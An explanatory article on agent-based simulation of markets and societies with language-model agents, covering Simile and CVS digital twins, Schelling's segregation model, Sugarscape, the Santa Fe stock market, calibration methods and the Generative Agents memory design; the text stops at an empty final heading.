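# Agent-based simulation of markets and societies built on foundation models: what scale and fidelity would require

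## The proposal to simulate people, populations and markets

Agent-based simulation is a way of studying a society or market from the bottom up. The researcher writes a program, called an agent-based model, that gives many simulated individuals rules for how they act and interact, then observes the overall pattern that results, such as an epidemic, a traffic jam or a price. Each simulated person, firm or trader is called an agent. AI assistants that carry out tasks for users are also called agents, but they are a different thing. The economist Thomas Schelling built one of the first agent-based models in the 1970s. His agents were coloured dots on a grid, and a dot moved when too few of its neighbours shared its colour.

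Researchers and companies now propose to replace rules of that kind with a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Language models are the main kind. Their training text contains a great deal of what people say about themselves and each other, so a suitable prompt can get a plausible reply for, say, a retired teacher in Ohio. The proposal is to simulate very many people at once this way, let them interact, and test products, policies and market rules on them before introducing these to the public.

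### Two versions of the idea

The most ambitious version comes from Simile, a startup that grew out of research at Stanford. Its chief executive, Joon Sung Park, led the 2023 experiment that put 25 language-model agents in a virtual town. In *The Simulation Company*, the February 2026 post that launched the firm, Simile writes that its goal is a foundation model able to forecast what people will do "in any situation, at any scale". In the longer term, it envisions "trillions of interacting decisions across individuals, organizations, cultures, and states". *Funds and Two Billion Valuation for Simile* (Daily Research News Online, 2026) quotes the firm's mission as simulating all eight billion people on earth.

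In Latent Space's *Simulation*, an interview from August 2026, Park says he expects that within some years there will be simulations that cost as much as training a foundation model. In Sequoia Capital's *Simulating Humans at Scale*, he describes a single run that might cost $100 million and take months, and would settle a question such as when bank runs happen or what the early signs of a collapsing democracy are. He says nobody does this today. Simile's runs are quick, and its customers usually start with thousands or tens of thousands of simulated people. In his essay *Simulation*, Park's co-founder Percy Liang names three obstacles: modelling people faithfully, computing whole populations efficiently, and producing probability estimates that users can trust. Simulating "any situation, at any scale" is therefore still a research programme.

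Investors have backed it quickly. Index Ventures led a first round of $100 million, and on 30 July 2026 Simile announced another $200 million, led by Greenoaks, at a valuation of $2 billion (Dina, 2026, *Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers*). In *Simulating Society at Scale* (2026), Index Ventures names CVS Health, Deloitte, Wealthfront and Gallup as customers that regularly use the product. Bain Capital Ventures, another investor, reports in its post *The Human Layer of AI* that revenue grew fivefold in five months, but gives no revenue figure.

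CVS Health, the American pharmacy chain, has published the most about how it uses the product. It works with digital twins, which are agents each built from data about one real, identifiable person. Dina puts their number at 400,000. IT Brew's *How CVS Health is exploring digital twin technology* (2026), which draws on an interview with the executive in charge, reports more than 100,000 twins, built on almost three million responses from more than 400,000 people. The response and participant totals match a research dataset described in the newsletter Turing Post, which has 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 social-science experiments. The 400,000 figure therefore probably counts people who took part in academic studies, not CVS customers. CVS's venture arm also owns part of Simile, so CVS has a financial interest in endorsing the product.

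In *Large Population Models*, Chopra (2025), of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects that AI research has concentrated on "digital humans", single lifelike characters, while epidemics and supply chain failures arise from contacts among millions of people. He wants researchers to build "digital societies". He argues that modellers have had to choose between scale and realistic behaviour. Epidemic models can cover a whole city but give the residents crude rules, while the language-model simulations he reviewed had between 25 and 1,000 agents. Other groups have since run far larger ones. Chopra's method queries the language model about representative types of people, then lets each of 8.4 million simulated New Yorkers draw a decision from the distribution for their type.

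MIT Media Lab's web page on the same project, *Large Population Models*, illustrates the point with a Brooklyn restaurant owner who changes her menu when eggs become expensive. Her customers eat differently, her suppliers reroute their vans, and local prices shift. To simulate this, enough owners have to react at about the right time and their reactions have to reach the right suppliers, but it hardly matters whether any one owner resembles an actual person.

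Both camps ultimately want lifelike agents and interactions, but they disagree about which to achieve first. Chopra's method treats a 31-year-old and a 34-year-old of the same type as interchangeable, so it cannot predict what a particular person would do. Simile can attempt such predictions, but Turing Post judges the public evidence for its approach to be strongest for limited studies of individuals and groups, which are far from simulating a working society.

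### From one patient to a market

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants to move repeat prescriptions from the counter to home delivery. It could simulate the change at any of four levels.

At the individual level, one agent simulates one patient, such as Ruth, who is 71 and takes blood pressure tablets, to predict whether she would accept delivery. The agent is a digital twin if the chain builds it from interviews with a real Ruth and from her past choices, and a persona if the chain only puts a two-line description of her into a prompt.

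The next level is the subpopulation, here all the chain's patients over 65. The chain assembles a synthetic population, several thousand agents whose ages, incomes and illnesses match the group's statistics. It asks each agent the question separately, and the result is a percentage.

In an ecosystem the agents affect each other. Ruth hears from a neighbour that a parcel came four days late and changes her mind about delivery. Confused patients ring the helpline, so the pharmacists who answer it have less time at the counter. The queue there grows, and other patients decide to try delivery after all.

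A market adds competitors, prices and rules of exchange. A rival chain keeps its counters open and advertises it, the courier firm raises its rates, an insurer changes what patients pay, and together these give Ruth a new set of choices.

The big step is from simulating a subpopulation to simulating an ecosystem, where agents interact. As long as the agents answer separately, a mistake about one person doesn't affect the others, and an opposite mistake about someone else may offset it. Once they interact, that person's neighbours react partly to the wrong answer.

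Commercial practice has hardly taken that step. CVS Health's *The Flight Simulator for Management*, a white paper from early 2026, describes four stages: agents that answer questions once, agents that experience a service over days or weeks, agents that talk to each other, and agents inside a simulated market. CVS had concentrated on the first two, had begun to explore the third, and planned the fourth for the coming year. The paper's main example concerns patients who do not take their medicines as prescribed. Researchers made the agents choose between competing features of the service, and trust in the pharmacy and confidence in correct handling ranked highest, ahead of convenience. The exercise took hours where earlier studies had taken weeks, though CVS already knew from those studies that experience and adherence are linked.

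### Two kinds of scale

"Scale" has two meanings in this debate. Population size, N, is the number of agents in a run. Model scale is the number of parameters in the model behind the agents and the amount of data and computation used to train it. A laptop can simulate a million agents in Schelling's segregation model, which uses no learned model, while the Stanford town used a very large model to simulate 25 residents.

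A simulation can easily include many agents if little is required of each one. *Can we simulate the world?* (aiscientist, 2026) discusses MatrAIx, a project with 8.3 billion persona agents for testing products, and notes that the project does not really claim to have recreated humanity. Park's interviewers at Latent Space described a similar approach to him, in which crossing every profession with every background produces a billion prompts. Park admired the size but answered that this method only retrieves statistics the model already contains. He said that if those statistics were right and detailed enough, the problem of simulation would be solved, but in his experience they are not.

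Some arithmetic supports him. If half of a group would accept delivery, the share found among N independent agents has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/N}$. That is 1.6 percentage points for a thousand agents, 0.16 for a hundred thousand, and almost zero for eight billion. But if the underlying model overstates acceptance by five points, adding agents does not reduce that error. Park himself says that customers ask for big populations so they can filter them, not to get stronger statistics. If one patient in a hundred has the condition that interests a customer, 100,000 agents include about 1,000 to question.

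Adding more agents provides a different kind of information when the agents interact, because a rumour or an infection may spread differently through a city than through a village. The five-point lean can be corrected, if at all, by scaling up the model. Park reports early signs that more data about people and more computation bring predictable gains, but he gives no figures.

### Four kinds of fidelity

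Whether a simulation is accurate depends on what it has to match. Four questions about the pharmacy separate the possibilities.

| Kind | What has to match | The pharmacy's question |
|---|---|---|
| Individual fidelity | An agent and the particular person it stands for | Does Ruth's agent accept delivery if Ruth does? |
| Distributional fidelity | The spread of answers among the agents and in the real group | Do the agents over 65 split between yes, no and undecided as the real patients do? |
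| Causal fidelity | The response to a change in conditions | If the chain drops a $5 delivery fee, does uptake rise by as much as it would among patients? |
| Aggregate fidelity | Results for the whole system | After a year, are the simulated prices, market shares and missed refills close to the real ones? |

Success on one row is weak evidence of success on the next. If 10,000 agents with perfect individual fidelity had their answers shuffled among them, the spread of answers would stay exactly the same, but the match between each agent and its person would drop to chance. Similarly, a program that gives last year's recorded answers to every question would produce an excellent distribution until the chain changed the fee.

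Simile's best-known accuracy figure, 85 per cent, concerns individual fidelity on survey answers, relative to how consistently people repeat their own. For groups, Park told Sequoia Capital, the firm uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

$$\mathrm{TVD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of real people who give answer $k$ and $q_k$ is the share of agents who do. If patients split 50, 30 and 20 per cent over three answers and the agents split 60, 25 and 15, the distance is 0.10. Park regards anything below 0.15 as quite strong evidence for a decision. That is a reasonable working standard for a question with several answers, but it is loose for a yes-or-no question, where the distance is the gap between the shares of patients and agents who say yes. If 45 per cent of patients and 59 per cent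 of agents favoured delivery, the distance would be 0.14, and the simulation would meet the standard despite getting the majority view wrong.

A high correlation can overstate causal fidelity. CVS Health cites a set of randomised experiments in which the simulated effects correlated above 0.9 with the real ones. This shows that the agents rank the effects well, but the correlation would be just as high if every simulated effect were three times too large. A chain deciding whether free delivery pays for itself needs to know the size of the effect.

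In discussing aggregate fidelity, Park distinguishes processes that converge from processes that diverge. He says links in a network always end up concentrated on a few hubs, so moderate errors in the agents do no harm. An election can go either way, so he would simulate it a hundred times and report how often each result appears. Convergence is reassuring about the outcome, but a pattern that emerges whatever the agents do is no evidence that they are lifelike. The hundred runs measure how much the simulation varies, which would not show a bias shared by all the agents because it would affect every run.

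### Predicting and simulating

Forecasting estimates what will happen, while simulation is supposed to estimate what would happen if somebody changed something. Liang explains the difference with computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-level hierarchy of predictions, interventions and counterfactuals.

Suppose 90 per cent of patients who already use home delivery refill on time, against 70 per cent of those who collect at the counter. If we know only that a patient uses delivery, we should predict a 90 per cent chance of refilling on time. This is $P(Y \mid X)$, the probability of an outcome given an observation. Moving everyone to delivery might not raise the counter patients to 90 per cent, because the better-organised patients may be the ones who signed up. The probability after such a move is $P(Y \mid do(X))$, the probability of the outcome when someone sets X deliberately. A counterfactual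 is about what would have happened in a particular past case. For example, if a pharmacy chain switched one town to delivery last spring and refills fell, the counterfactual question is whether they would have fallen anyway. A simulator can address this by restarting from the same state with one setting changed.

Park thinks most customers want the second and third kinds of answer. A forecast that sales will collapse in two quarters is useful to a manager only if she also learns what would prevent it, and that may depend on something she wasn't measuring. In his example, a carmaker finds the best way to market an electric car, but the campaign makes its petrol cars look worse and total sales fall. Experiments could in principle reveal such effects, but history can't be rerun, and trials that change one variable while holding everything else equal are rare and expensive.

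Chopra reaches the same conclusion from economics. He cites the Lucas critique, the argument that past data alone cannot show a policy's effect because people adapt their behaviour to the policy. An agent-based model includes that adaptation. He also cites work in which he and colleagues simulated delaying the second dose of a Covid vaccine to find when this would lower total deaths, which no government could have tested in a trial in time.

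This is an advantage of simulation, but it depends entirely on how the agents adapt. Liang calls simulators causal models of the world. An epidemic model is causal to the extent that it represents the mechanism of infection correctly. When a language model predicts what Ruth would do if delivery were free, the prediction may reflect an association in its training text, like the 90 per cent above. Only a comparison with real people who faced the change can show whether it does.

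The fidelity a simulation needs depends on the decision it informs. One of Park's interviewers at Latent Space imagined a politician with 50 per cent approval and a damaging story about to break, and asked why anyone would pay for a simulation when the advice would be the same whether approval fell to 40 or 20 per cent. Park replied that people misjudge magnitudes all the time, including those of effects that look obvious afterwards. The pharmacy choosing between two letters to patients needs to know only which one works better, but setting the delivery fee requires knowing the size of an effect. Park mentions one customer who needs the forecast itself, the investor trying to beat the stock market. That investor needs the simulation to get the whole system right, including prices.

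## How rule-based agent models work

Traffic engineers, epidemiologists and economists have used agent-based models for decades, with decision rules that a programmer writes by hand. Newer proposals use foundation models in place of these rules but keep most of the other parts, including some old problems.

### One step of a simulation

A simulation advances in steps. In each step every agent updates its own condition, then the surroundings change, and the computer starts again. Chopra writes the agent's part as

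$$s_i(t+1) = f\Big(s_i(t),\ \bigoplus_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i(t)} m_{ij}(t),\ \ell(\cdot \mid s_i(t)),\ e(t;\theta)\Big)$$

and the part for the surroundings as

$$e(t+1) = g\big(s(t),\, e(t),\, \theta\big)$$

Let agent $i$ be Ruth, the 71-year-old pharmacy customer. Her state $s_i(t)$ is everything the model records about her at step $t$, such as her age, her medicines and whether she collects them at the counter. The set $\mathcal{N}_i(t)$ contains her neighbours, the agents who can affect her at that step, wherever they live. The message $m_{ij}(t)$ is what reaches her from neighbour $j$, which could be news of a late parcel or, in an epidemic model, an infection. The symbol $\bigoplus$ stands for any way of combining the messages, such as adding or averaging them.

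Ruth's decision rule, $\ell$, gives the probability of each choice open to her in her present state. The environment, $e(t;\theta)$, includes the delivery fee and the queue at the counter. The model's parameters, $\theta$, are numbers that stay fixed during a run, such as how strongly a late parcel puts people off. The function $f$ computes Ruth's next state from all of these, and the function $g$ updates the environment from the states of all the agents, $s(t)$. If many patients go back to the counter, the queue grows, and Ruth faces a longer wait in the next step.

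A real rule can be short. Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *On the limits of agency in agent-based models*, give agent $i$ this chance of catching Covid in one step:

$$p_i(t) = 1 - e^{-\beta\, S_i\, c_i(t)}$$

$S_i$ is the agent's susceptibility, and $c_i(t)$ is the share of the agent's contacts who are infected at that step. The parameter $\beta$ sets how readily the disease passes between people. With $\beta = 0.5$, a susceptibility of 1 and two infected people among ten contacts, the chance of infection is $1 - e^{-0.1}$, or about 9.5 per cent. The program then draws a random number to determine whether the agent is infected.

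A standard economic model assumes that supply equals demand, or that everyone has already chosen the best response to everyone else, and solves for the state in which this holds. Axtell and Farmer's (2025) survey, *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, presents agent-based models as a way to relax such assumptions. The modeller sets the agents' starting conditions and runs the simulation, which may or may not settle into equilibrium.

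### Schelling's segregation model by hand

Thomas Schelling's model is small enough to run on paper. Twelve people stand in a row, six of type X and six of type O. Each is content if at least one person directly beside them is of the same type. We check each person in turn, from left to right, and a discontented person moves to the nearest spot where they would be content.

| Stage | Row |
|---|---|
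| Start | X X O X O O O X X O X O |
| The third person moves one place right | X X X O O O O X X O X O |
| The tenth person moves one place right | X X X O O O O X X X O O |

Five people are discontented at the start: the third, fourth, tenth, eleventh and twelfth. When the third person, an O, steps past the X on the right, that X ends up beside another X and no longer wants to move. The tenth person's move satisfies the last two in the same way, and now everybody is content. Of the eleven adjacent pairs in the row, four matched at the start and eight match at the end. Six people now have nobody of the other type next to them, up from two.

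Nobody asked for that much separation. Alternating pairs, X X O O and so on, would have satisfied all twelve with only six matches.

Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, ran a longer version with 70 people lined up in random order. Each person looked at the four nearest people on either side and wanted at least four of those eight to be of the same type. At first 26 were discontented. After two rounds of moves all 70 were content, but they stood in six solid blocks averaging twelve people, and 81.5 per cent of neighbours were of the same type. Thirty people had no neighbour of the other type. Each person who moves makes the old neighbourhood less attractive to others of the same type and the new one more attractive, which prompts further moves.

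Schelling then used a board of 13 by 16 squares with some left empty. When people wanted about a third of their neighbours to be like them, segregation was slight, with fewer than 1.5 similar neighbours for each different one. When they wanted half, the ratio rose to four or more. Changing the order of moves changed the map a good deal but hardly affected how segregated it was.

In one variant of Schelling's model, people had no objection to the other group and only wanted three similar neighbours among the eight surrounding squares. The board still separated about as sharply as when everyone insisted on half. This matters for fidelity because an observer with only the final map couldn't tell which rule had produced it. Schelling concluded that aggregate patterns usually don't reveal individual motives.

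The effect of a rule can also be counterintuitive. In *Models of Segregation* (Schelling, 1969), people enter or leave a single shared district according to its racial mixture, and in one version the district always ends up all black or all white. Schelling found that if the least tolerant 60 per cent of each group refused any mixture, a stable district of forty black and forty white residents became possible. Fewer people wanted to enter, so neither group could drive the other out.

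Schelling left out organised discrimination and differences in income, so his model is not a history of American cities. He accepted that both might deserve attention before his own subject. An online notebook entry, *The Schelling Model* (2012), calls the model beautiful but denies that it has anything to do with the origins of racial segregation as practised in America.

### An artificial society and an artificial stock market

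In their 1996 book *Growing Artificial Societies*, Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell described Sugarscape, a model in which agents live on a grid where sugar grows. Agents differ in how far they can see and how much sugar they burn per step. At each step, an agent moves to the best free square it can see and eats or stores the sugar there. An agent that runs out of sugar dies. Before long, a few agents hold much of the sugar and most hold little, although the rules include nothing about inequality.

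The two then added a second good, spice, which agents also need. An agent with too much of one good and too little of the other can barter with a neighbour at a price they agree on. Economist Writing Every Day's *Why Agent-Based Modeling Never Happened in Economics* (2022) describes the results as toy models in which simple two-good economies emerged.

Agents in Sugarscape trade at local prices, with no auctioneer to announce the single price that textbook theory usually assumes. Axtell later proved that the computation needed for trade at local prices grows only in proportion to the number of agents and the square of the number of goods. Axtell and Farmer know of no method with such a guarantee for finding a single set of prices for everyone. Sugarscape is a good demonstration that exchange can organise itself, but it provides no evidence about the price of real sugar because the agents'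 tastes and the landscape are invented.

In the Sugarscape rules described so far, an agent never changes how it decides. A group at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico built a stock market whose traders revise their own rules. Arthur, Holland and colleagues (1996), in *Asset Pricing Under Endogenous Expectations in an Artificial Stock Market*, start from a puzzle about what a share is worth:

$$p_t = \beta \sum_j w_{j,t}\big(E_j[d_{t+1}] + E_j[p_{t+1}]\big)$$

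Here $p_t$ is today's price and $E_j$ is what trader $j$ expects of the next dividend, $d_{t+1}$, and the next price, $p_{t+1}$. The weight $w_{j,t}$ is larger for traders whose forecasts are more certain, and $\beta$ discounts for interest (it is not the $\beta$ in the infection rule). If all traders are identical and know it, they can deduce the price from expected dividends. If they differ, each must guess what the others expect while the others do the same. This reasoning never ends, so the traders can only try out theories and see which ones work.

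Each simulated trader chooses between a stock with a varying dividend and a bond with fixed interest. The trader holds several forecasting rules and acts on those that have predicted best. Each rule has a condition and a forecast, such as "if the price has been rising, it will keep rising." The program discards poor rules and makes new ones by altering and recombining good ones.

The result depended on how fast the traders learned. When they revised their rules slowly, the price settled at the level standard theory predicts and few shares changed hands. When they revised them faster, which the group considered more realistic, some traders began to follow trends and profited from it. Bubbles and crashes appeared, and calm periods alternated with turbulent ones. This clustered volatility is one of the stylised facts of finance, the statistical regularities found in nearly all markets. LeBaron,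 Arthur and Palmer (1999), in *Time series properties of an artificial stock market*, confirmed that the simulated prices reproduce several known features of real ones.

In the Santa Fe market, turbulence arose from the traders' reactions to one another, which made the model a serious rival to the view that prices move only when news arrives. Axtell and Farmer cite an analysis finding that only about a third of the S&P 500's hundred largest daily moves between 1946 and 1987 coincided with real news. The Santa Fe market matched real data only qualitatively, and later models were the first to match it quantitatively.

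### Calibration

All three models illustrate a mechanism, and parameters chosen by hand are good enough for that. A model of a particular town needs calibration, which means setting its free parameters so that its output matches observed data. Modellers can look up some values instead of fitting them. For example, housing records show how much sellers cut the asking price of a flat that hasn't sold in two months (Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona, 2024, *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models*).

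We estimate the other parameters by running the model, comparing its output with the data, and adjusting the values. For example, in a town where 70 per cent of people's neighbours are of their own group, the unknown parameter might be the share of similar neighbours that residents demand. We try one-third and one-half, running the model several times at each value because the starting positions are random. Going by Schelling's ratios, one-third gives less than 60 per cent similar neighbours and one-half gives 80 per cent or more. The answer probably lies between them, so we try 0.4 next and keep adjusting until the model's result is close to 70 per cent.

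With several outputs to match, the modeller needs a single score for the misfit, called the loss. A common form is

$$L(\theta) = \sum_k w_k\big(a_k(\theta) - b_k\big)^2$$

where $a_k(\theta)$ is the simulated value of statistic $k$ under parameters $\theta$, $b_k$ is its real value, and $w_k$ is its weight, usually larger for statistics measured more precisely. The weights and statistics are the modeller's choice. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona think people neglect the choice of statistics, although it largely determines which parameters the data can reveal. If a labour-market model has to match only unemployment and wages, many assumptions about how hard people look for work may pass. Adding the length of job searches narrows them down.

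Statisticians would prefer to use the likelihood, the probability $p(y \mid \theta)$ that a model with parameters $\theta$ produces exactly the observed data $y$. With it, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each parameter value in the light of the data:

$$\pi(\theta \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid \theta)\,\pi(\theta)}{p(y)}$$

Here $\pi(\theta)$ is what we believed about $\theta$ beforehand and $p(y)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. For an agent-based model, we usually can't compute the likelihood $p(y \mid \theta)$. The data typically contain totals, such as the number of cases each day, and little information about who infected whom, so we would have to add up the probabilities of all the individual histories that lead to those totals. The program can simulate histories one at a time, but there are too many to add up. Even twelve people who are each either infected or healthy on each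 of ten days have $2^{120}$ possible histories, a number with 37 digits.

Likelihood-free methods rely on running the model, which is easy. In approximate Bayesian computation, the modeller draws a parameter value at random from the plausible range, runs the simulation, and keeps the value if the result is close enough to the data. After thousands of draws, the kept values approximate $\pi(\theta \mid y)$. In the town example, the data determine the demand precisely if the kept values all lie near 0.4, but not if they are spread from 0.3 to 0.5. A newer method, neural posterior estimation, trains a neural network on many simulated pairs of parameters and results, then uses it to infer the parameters behind the real data.

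Gradient-based methods calculate how much the average output shifts when each parameter changes slightly, so the computer can move all the parameters at once towards a better fit. This is difficult in agent-based models because agents make yes-or-no decisions. Raising the demanded share of similar neighbours from 0.500 to 0.501 may affect nobody, or it may tip one household and set off a chain of moves. Chopra and colleagues therefore use smoothing, which replaces a sudden jump with a gradual curve, and reparameterisation, which separates the random draws from the parameters. They used this approach to fit three parameters of their New York model to recorded Covid cases and unemployment. The smoothed model differs slightly from the original, and a search that only moves towards better fits can get stuck at a good one when a better one exists elsewhere.

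Comparisons haven't shown one method to be best overall. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona cite one on four simple models in which Bayesian methods did better, and another on 41 models in which no method was clearly best.

### When several parameter sets fit

Quite different parameter settings can match the data equally well, and better search does not solve this problem. Suppose infection depends on the number of daily contacts and the chance of transmission per contact. Ten contacts at 2 per cent and five contacts at 4 per cent both give an average of 0.2 new infections a day, and the early case curves look nearly the same. If the city then limits everyone to five contacts a day, transmission halves in the first version and stays the same in the second. Even a perfect fit to past cases does not show which version is right, but data on contacts would.

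Decision rules can be just as hard to tell apart. Under one of Schelling's rules, residents stay if at least half of their neighbours are similar to them; under another, they stay if at least three are. A resident with three similar neighbours and five empty squares stays under both rules, but if five people from the other group move in, the resident leaves under the first and stays under the second. Clustered volatility also has more than one possible explanation. Learning traders can produce it, but in 2012 Farmer and two colleagues obtained it from traders who all bought on fundamental value, once those traders could borrow to invest. A regulator who wanted calmer markets would need to know which mechanism was causing the volatility.

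Modellers should keep all the parameter sets that fit and run the policy under each. If the results agree, the uncertainty about parameters doesn't matter for that decision. If they disagree, the modeller at least knows what to measure next.

### Strengths, criticisms and replies

The rules are readable, so a factory manager can dispute one such as "if stock falls below a threshold, raise production by 10 per cent". Reruns take little compute and give exactly the same result when the starting conditions and random numbers are the same, so a researcher can change one rule and attribute the difference to it. Axtell and Farmer call each run a sufficiency theorem because it shows that these agents with these rules are enough to produce this outcome, though not that the real outcome came about in the same way.

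Researchers can trace what causes a rule-based model's results, so they can catch one another's mistakes. In 1992 the biologists Martin Nowak and Robert May placed simple agents on a grid to play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both cheat. Cooperation survived in intricate moving patterns. A year later Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance showed that this depended on all agents updating at the same instant. When agents updated at different times, the patterns broke up and cheating took over.

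The method also has practical successes. Axtell and Farmer report that few people now build traffic models any other way. Before the Nasdaq stock exchange switched from pricing in fractions of a dollar to pennies, it commissioned an agent-based model calibrated on its own records, and most of the model's predictions came true. Comparing those predictions with what happened was validation, a test on data not used to build or calibrate the model, which is much stronger evidence than a match to familiar patterns.

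Economists have still been slow to adopt agent-based models. Writing a theory as a program forces critics to address the theory rather than its wording, but Economist Writing Every Day points out that economics was already highly mathematical and had enough formality. The more damaging complaint is that the rules are arbitrary. An economist who assumes that people maximise something can apply the same approach to shoppers, banks and politicians, whereas an agent-based modeller can pick a different rule of thumb for each. Critics also object to the number of free parameters. Testing ten values of each parameter takes a thousand combinations for three parameters and ten billion for ten. A model with that much freedom can also reproduce a few stylised facts for the wrong reasons.

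Axtell and Farmer, who both build such models, respond to concerns about the number of parameters by pointing out that Schelling's model and Sugarscape have only a few, and that data can set the values of many parameters in larger models, such as those of electricity markets. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona add that economists who assume maximisation also make arbitrary choices, which are hidden in the functions that people supposedly maximise. Their main answer is to use more data. In a model of the pandemic in New York, Pangallo and colleagues took people's movements from mobile phone records instead of inventing rules for commuting and school runs, and represented the fear of infection by a single parameter. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona also want modellers to test each assumption and keep it only if it improves forecasts of data the model has not seen.

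This works well where detailed records exist, but recorded movements can't respond to a policy that nobody has tried. The agents no longer decide anything the modeller copies from data, so the single fear parameter has to account for all their adaptation. Records of individuals are also often missing, and official statistics give only totals. Axtell and Farmer describe how households and firms invented to match those totals may be inconsistent with one another, which throws the simulated economy off course from the start. They call this an open problem, and regard models that recover individual behaviour from detailed data as still in their infancy.

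Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona concede that the field has no general account of how imperfectly rational people decide, and nothing as convenient as the assumption that people maximise. They list laboratory experiments, psychology and large language models among the candidates for filling this gap.

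## What changes when a language model makes the decisions

The equations for one step of a simulation included Ruth's decision rule, $\ell$, which sets the probability of each of her choices. Traditional modellers write this rule by hand, but newer simulations replace it with a language model. A program describes Ruth's state in words, the model continues the text, and the program extracts her choice from the continuation. Her neighbours, the queue at the counter and the sequence of steps can stay the same.

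*SocioVerse2* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2026) describes a simulation framework that makes this substitution easy. It represents behaviour as $B = f(P, E)$, where $P$ is the population and $E$ the environment, and a separate function then updates the environment. The decision function $f$ can be a hand-written rule, a language model or a mixture, but it must return its answer in the same format, such as "move" plus the name of a district. A researcher can therefore run the same residents in the same city twice and change only how the residents decide.

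In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026) used a language model for one agent's comparison of its neighbours in Schelling's segregation model. The grid held roughly 320 agents, and the others compared neighbours with a line of code. The remaining agent received a sentence from each neighbour, either "Sky is beautiful" or "Fire is beautiful", and the language model sorted the neighbours into similar and different. Ordinary code still decided whether the agent was content and where it moved. The share of contented agents rose from about 65 per cent to nearly 100 both with and without the language model. Twenty runs took about 2 seconds without the language model and 8,917 seconds, or about two and a half hours, with it.

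The matching curves are weak evidence, because one agent is 0.3 per cent of the population and the estimates had a margin of error of up to five points either way. The preliminary tests are more informative. The smallest of four language models wrongly told a blue agent that "The sky is beautiful" came from someone different, and the next smallest got stuck when it had three neighbours to sort. The two larger models made no mistakes.

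### One decision

Suppose the pharmacy offers Ruth home delivery. The program builds a prompt that begins with her persona, a 71-year-old who lives alone and collects her blood pressure tablets at the counter. It adds a few memories, such as a neighbour's parcel that came four days late. Then it describes the situation, a $5 delivery fee and a fifteen-minute queue at the pharmacy, and asks the model what Ruth does.

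The language model computes a probability for each possible next word, draws a word, adds it to the text and repeats. Ruth might reply that she would rather keep going to the counter because of what happened next door. The program must turn this reply into an action the simulation supports, here "collect", either by requiring a fixed format or by having a model classify it. Code then adds Ruth to the queue and records the decision in her memories.

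If we ran the same prompt a thousand times, the share of "collect" replies would estimate $\ell$ for Ruth in that state. A hand-written rule might make her accept delivery whenever the fee is below $3, and anyone could read that threshold in the program. With a language model, we have to try different fees to find out whether she switches and at what fee.

### The memory design of Generative Agents

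Ruth's prompt can hold only part of her past. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *Generative Agents* when they built Smallville, a virtual town at Stanford with 25 residents. They used a version of ChatGPT that accepted only short prompts, and irrelevant memories could distract it. Many later simulations started from their solution.

Each agent has a memory stream, a dated list of everything it has observed, in plain sentences. To choose what goes into a prompt, the program scores every memory:

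$$\text{score} = \alpha_1 \cdot \text{recency} + \alpha_2 \cdot \text{importance} + \alpha_3 \cdot \text{relevance}$$

Recency starts at 1 and falls by 0.5% for every simulated hour since the program last retrieved the memory. Importance is a number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the memory enters the stream. Cleaning a room got 2, and asking a crush out on a date got 8. To calculate relevance, the program converts the memory and the present situation into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measures how closely the lists align. It then rescales each component so that the lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Park and colleagues set the weight of each component to 1.

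Suppose Ruth is considering delivery and has three memories, with importance scores of 2, 5 and 8 and relevance scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3. She has not recalled any of them since the event.

| Ruth's memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought bread an hour ago | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Heard two days ago about the late parcel | 0.63 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.13 |
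| Went to a family wedding a week ago | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1.17 |

The memory of the late parcel goes into the prompt first. If the modeller had tripled the weight on importance, the wedding would have scored 3.17 and the parcel 3.13, so a prompt with room for only one memory would have included the wedding instead.

Retrieval alone gives poor answers to some questions. When asked whom he would like to spend an hour with, Klaus, a student in Smallville, chose the dorm neighbour he passed most often. Park and colleagues therefore added reflection. When the importance scores of recent events total more than 150, which happens two or three times a day, the program gives the language model the latest 100 memories and prompts it for broad questions they could answer. It then retrieves memories for each question, prompts the model for conclusions that cite the supporting records, and stores these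 conclusions as new memories. With reflection, Klaus's memories include the conclusion that he is dedicated to research, and he chooses Maria, who shares that dedication.

Planning keeps behaviour consistent over hours. If the program only prompted the model for what the agent Klaus would do now, he would eat lunch at 12, again at 12.30 and again at 1. So each morning the model drafts a day in five to eight parts, then divides it into hours and finally into actions of 5 to 15 minutes. At each step the program prompts the model to decide whether the agent should react to what it has just seen. If so, the model rewrites the rest of the plan.

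### What the 25 agents did

Park and colleagues gave one agent, Isabella, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party and another, Sam, the intention to run for mayor. After two simulated days, 13 of the 25 agents knew about the party and 8 knew about Sam's candidacy. The researchers checked each agent's claim to know by finding the conversation in which it had heard the news. Five of the 12 agents who had heard about the party from others came. Of the other seven, three said they had other commitments, and four said they were interested but had made no plan to go. Over the two days, the number of pairs of agents who knew each other rose from about 50 to 222, out of a possible 300.

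In the formal evaluation, a hundred people each watched a replay of one agent's life and ranked five sets of interview answers by believability. The full design scored 29.9 on a scale that works like chess ratings. It scored 26.9 without reflection, 25.6 without reflection or planning, and 21.2 with no access to the memory stream. Crowd workers who wrote answers in character scored 23.0, though their answers were not meant to represent the best a person could do.

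This is good evidence that memory, reflection and planning make the characters more convincing. It isn't evidence of any of the four kinds of fidelity, because Klaus is fictional and nobody knows how fast news of a party spreads in a comparable real town. A viewer can also find a character believable and miss a fault that all the characters share. For example, the agents were too polite and cooperative, which the researchers attributed to the training that makes the model a helpful assistant. Isabella rarely refused a suggestion for her party, and she gradually took on other people's interests. In a study of how rumours or opinions spread, this could change the result.

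### Who runs the world

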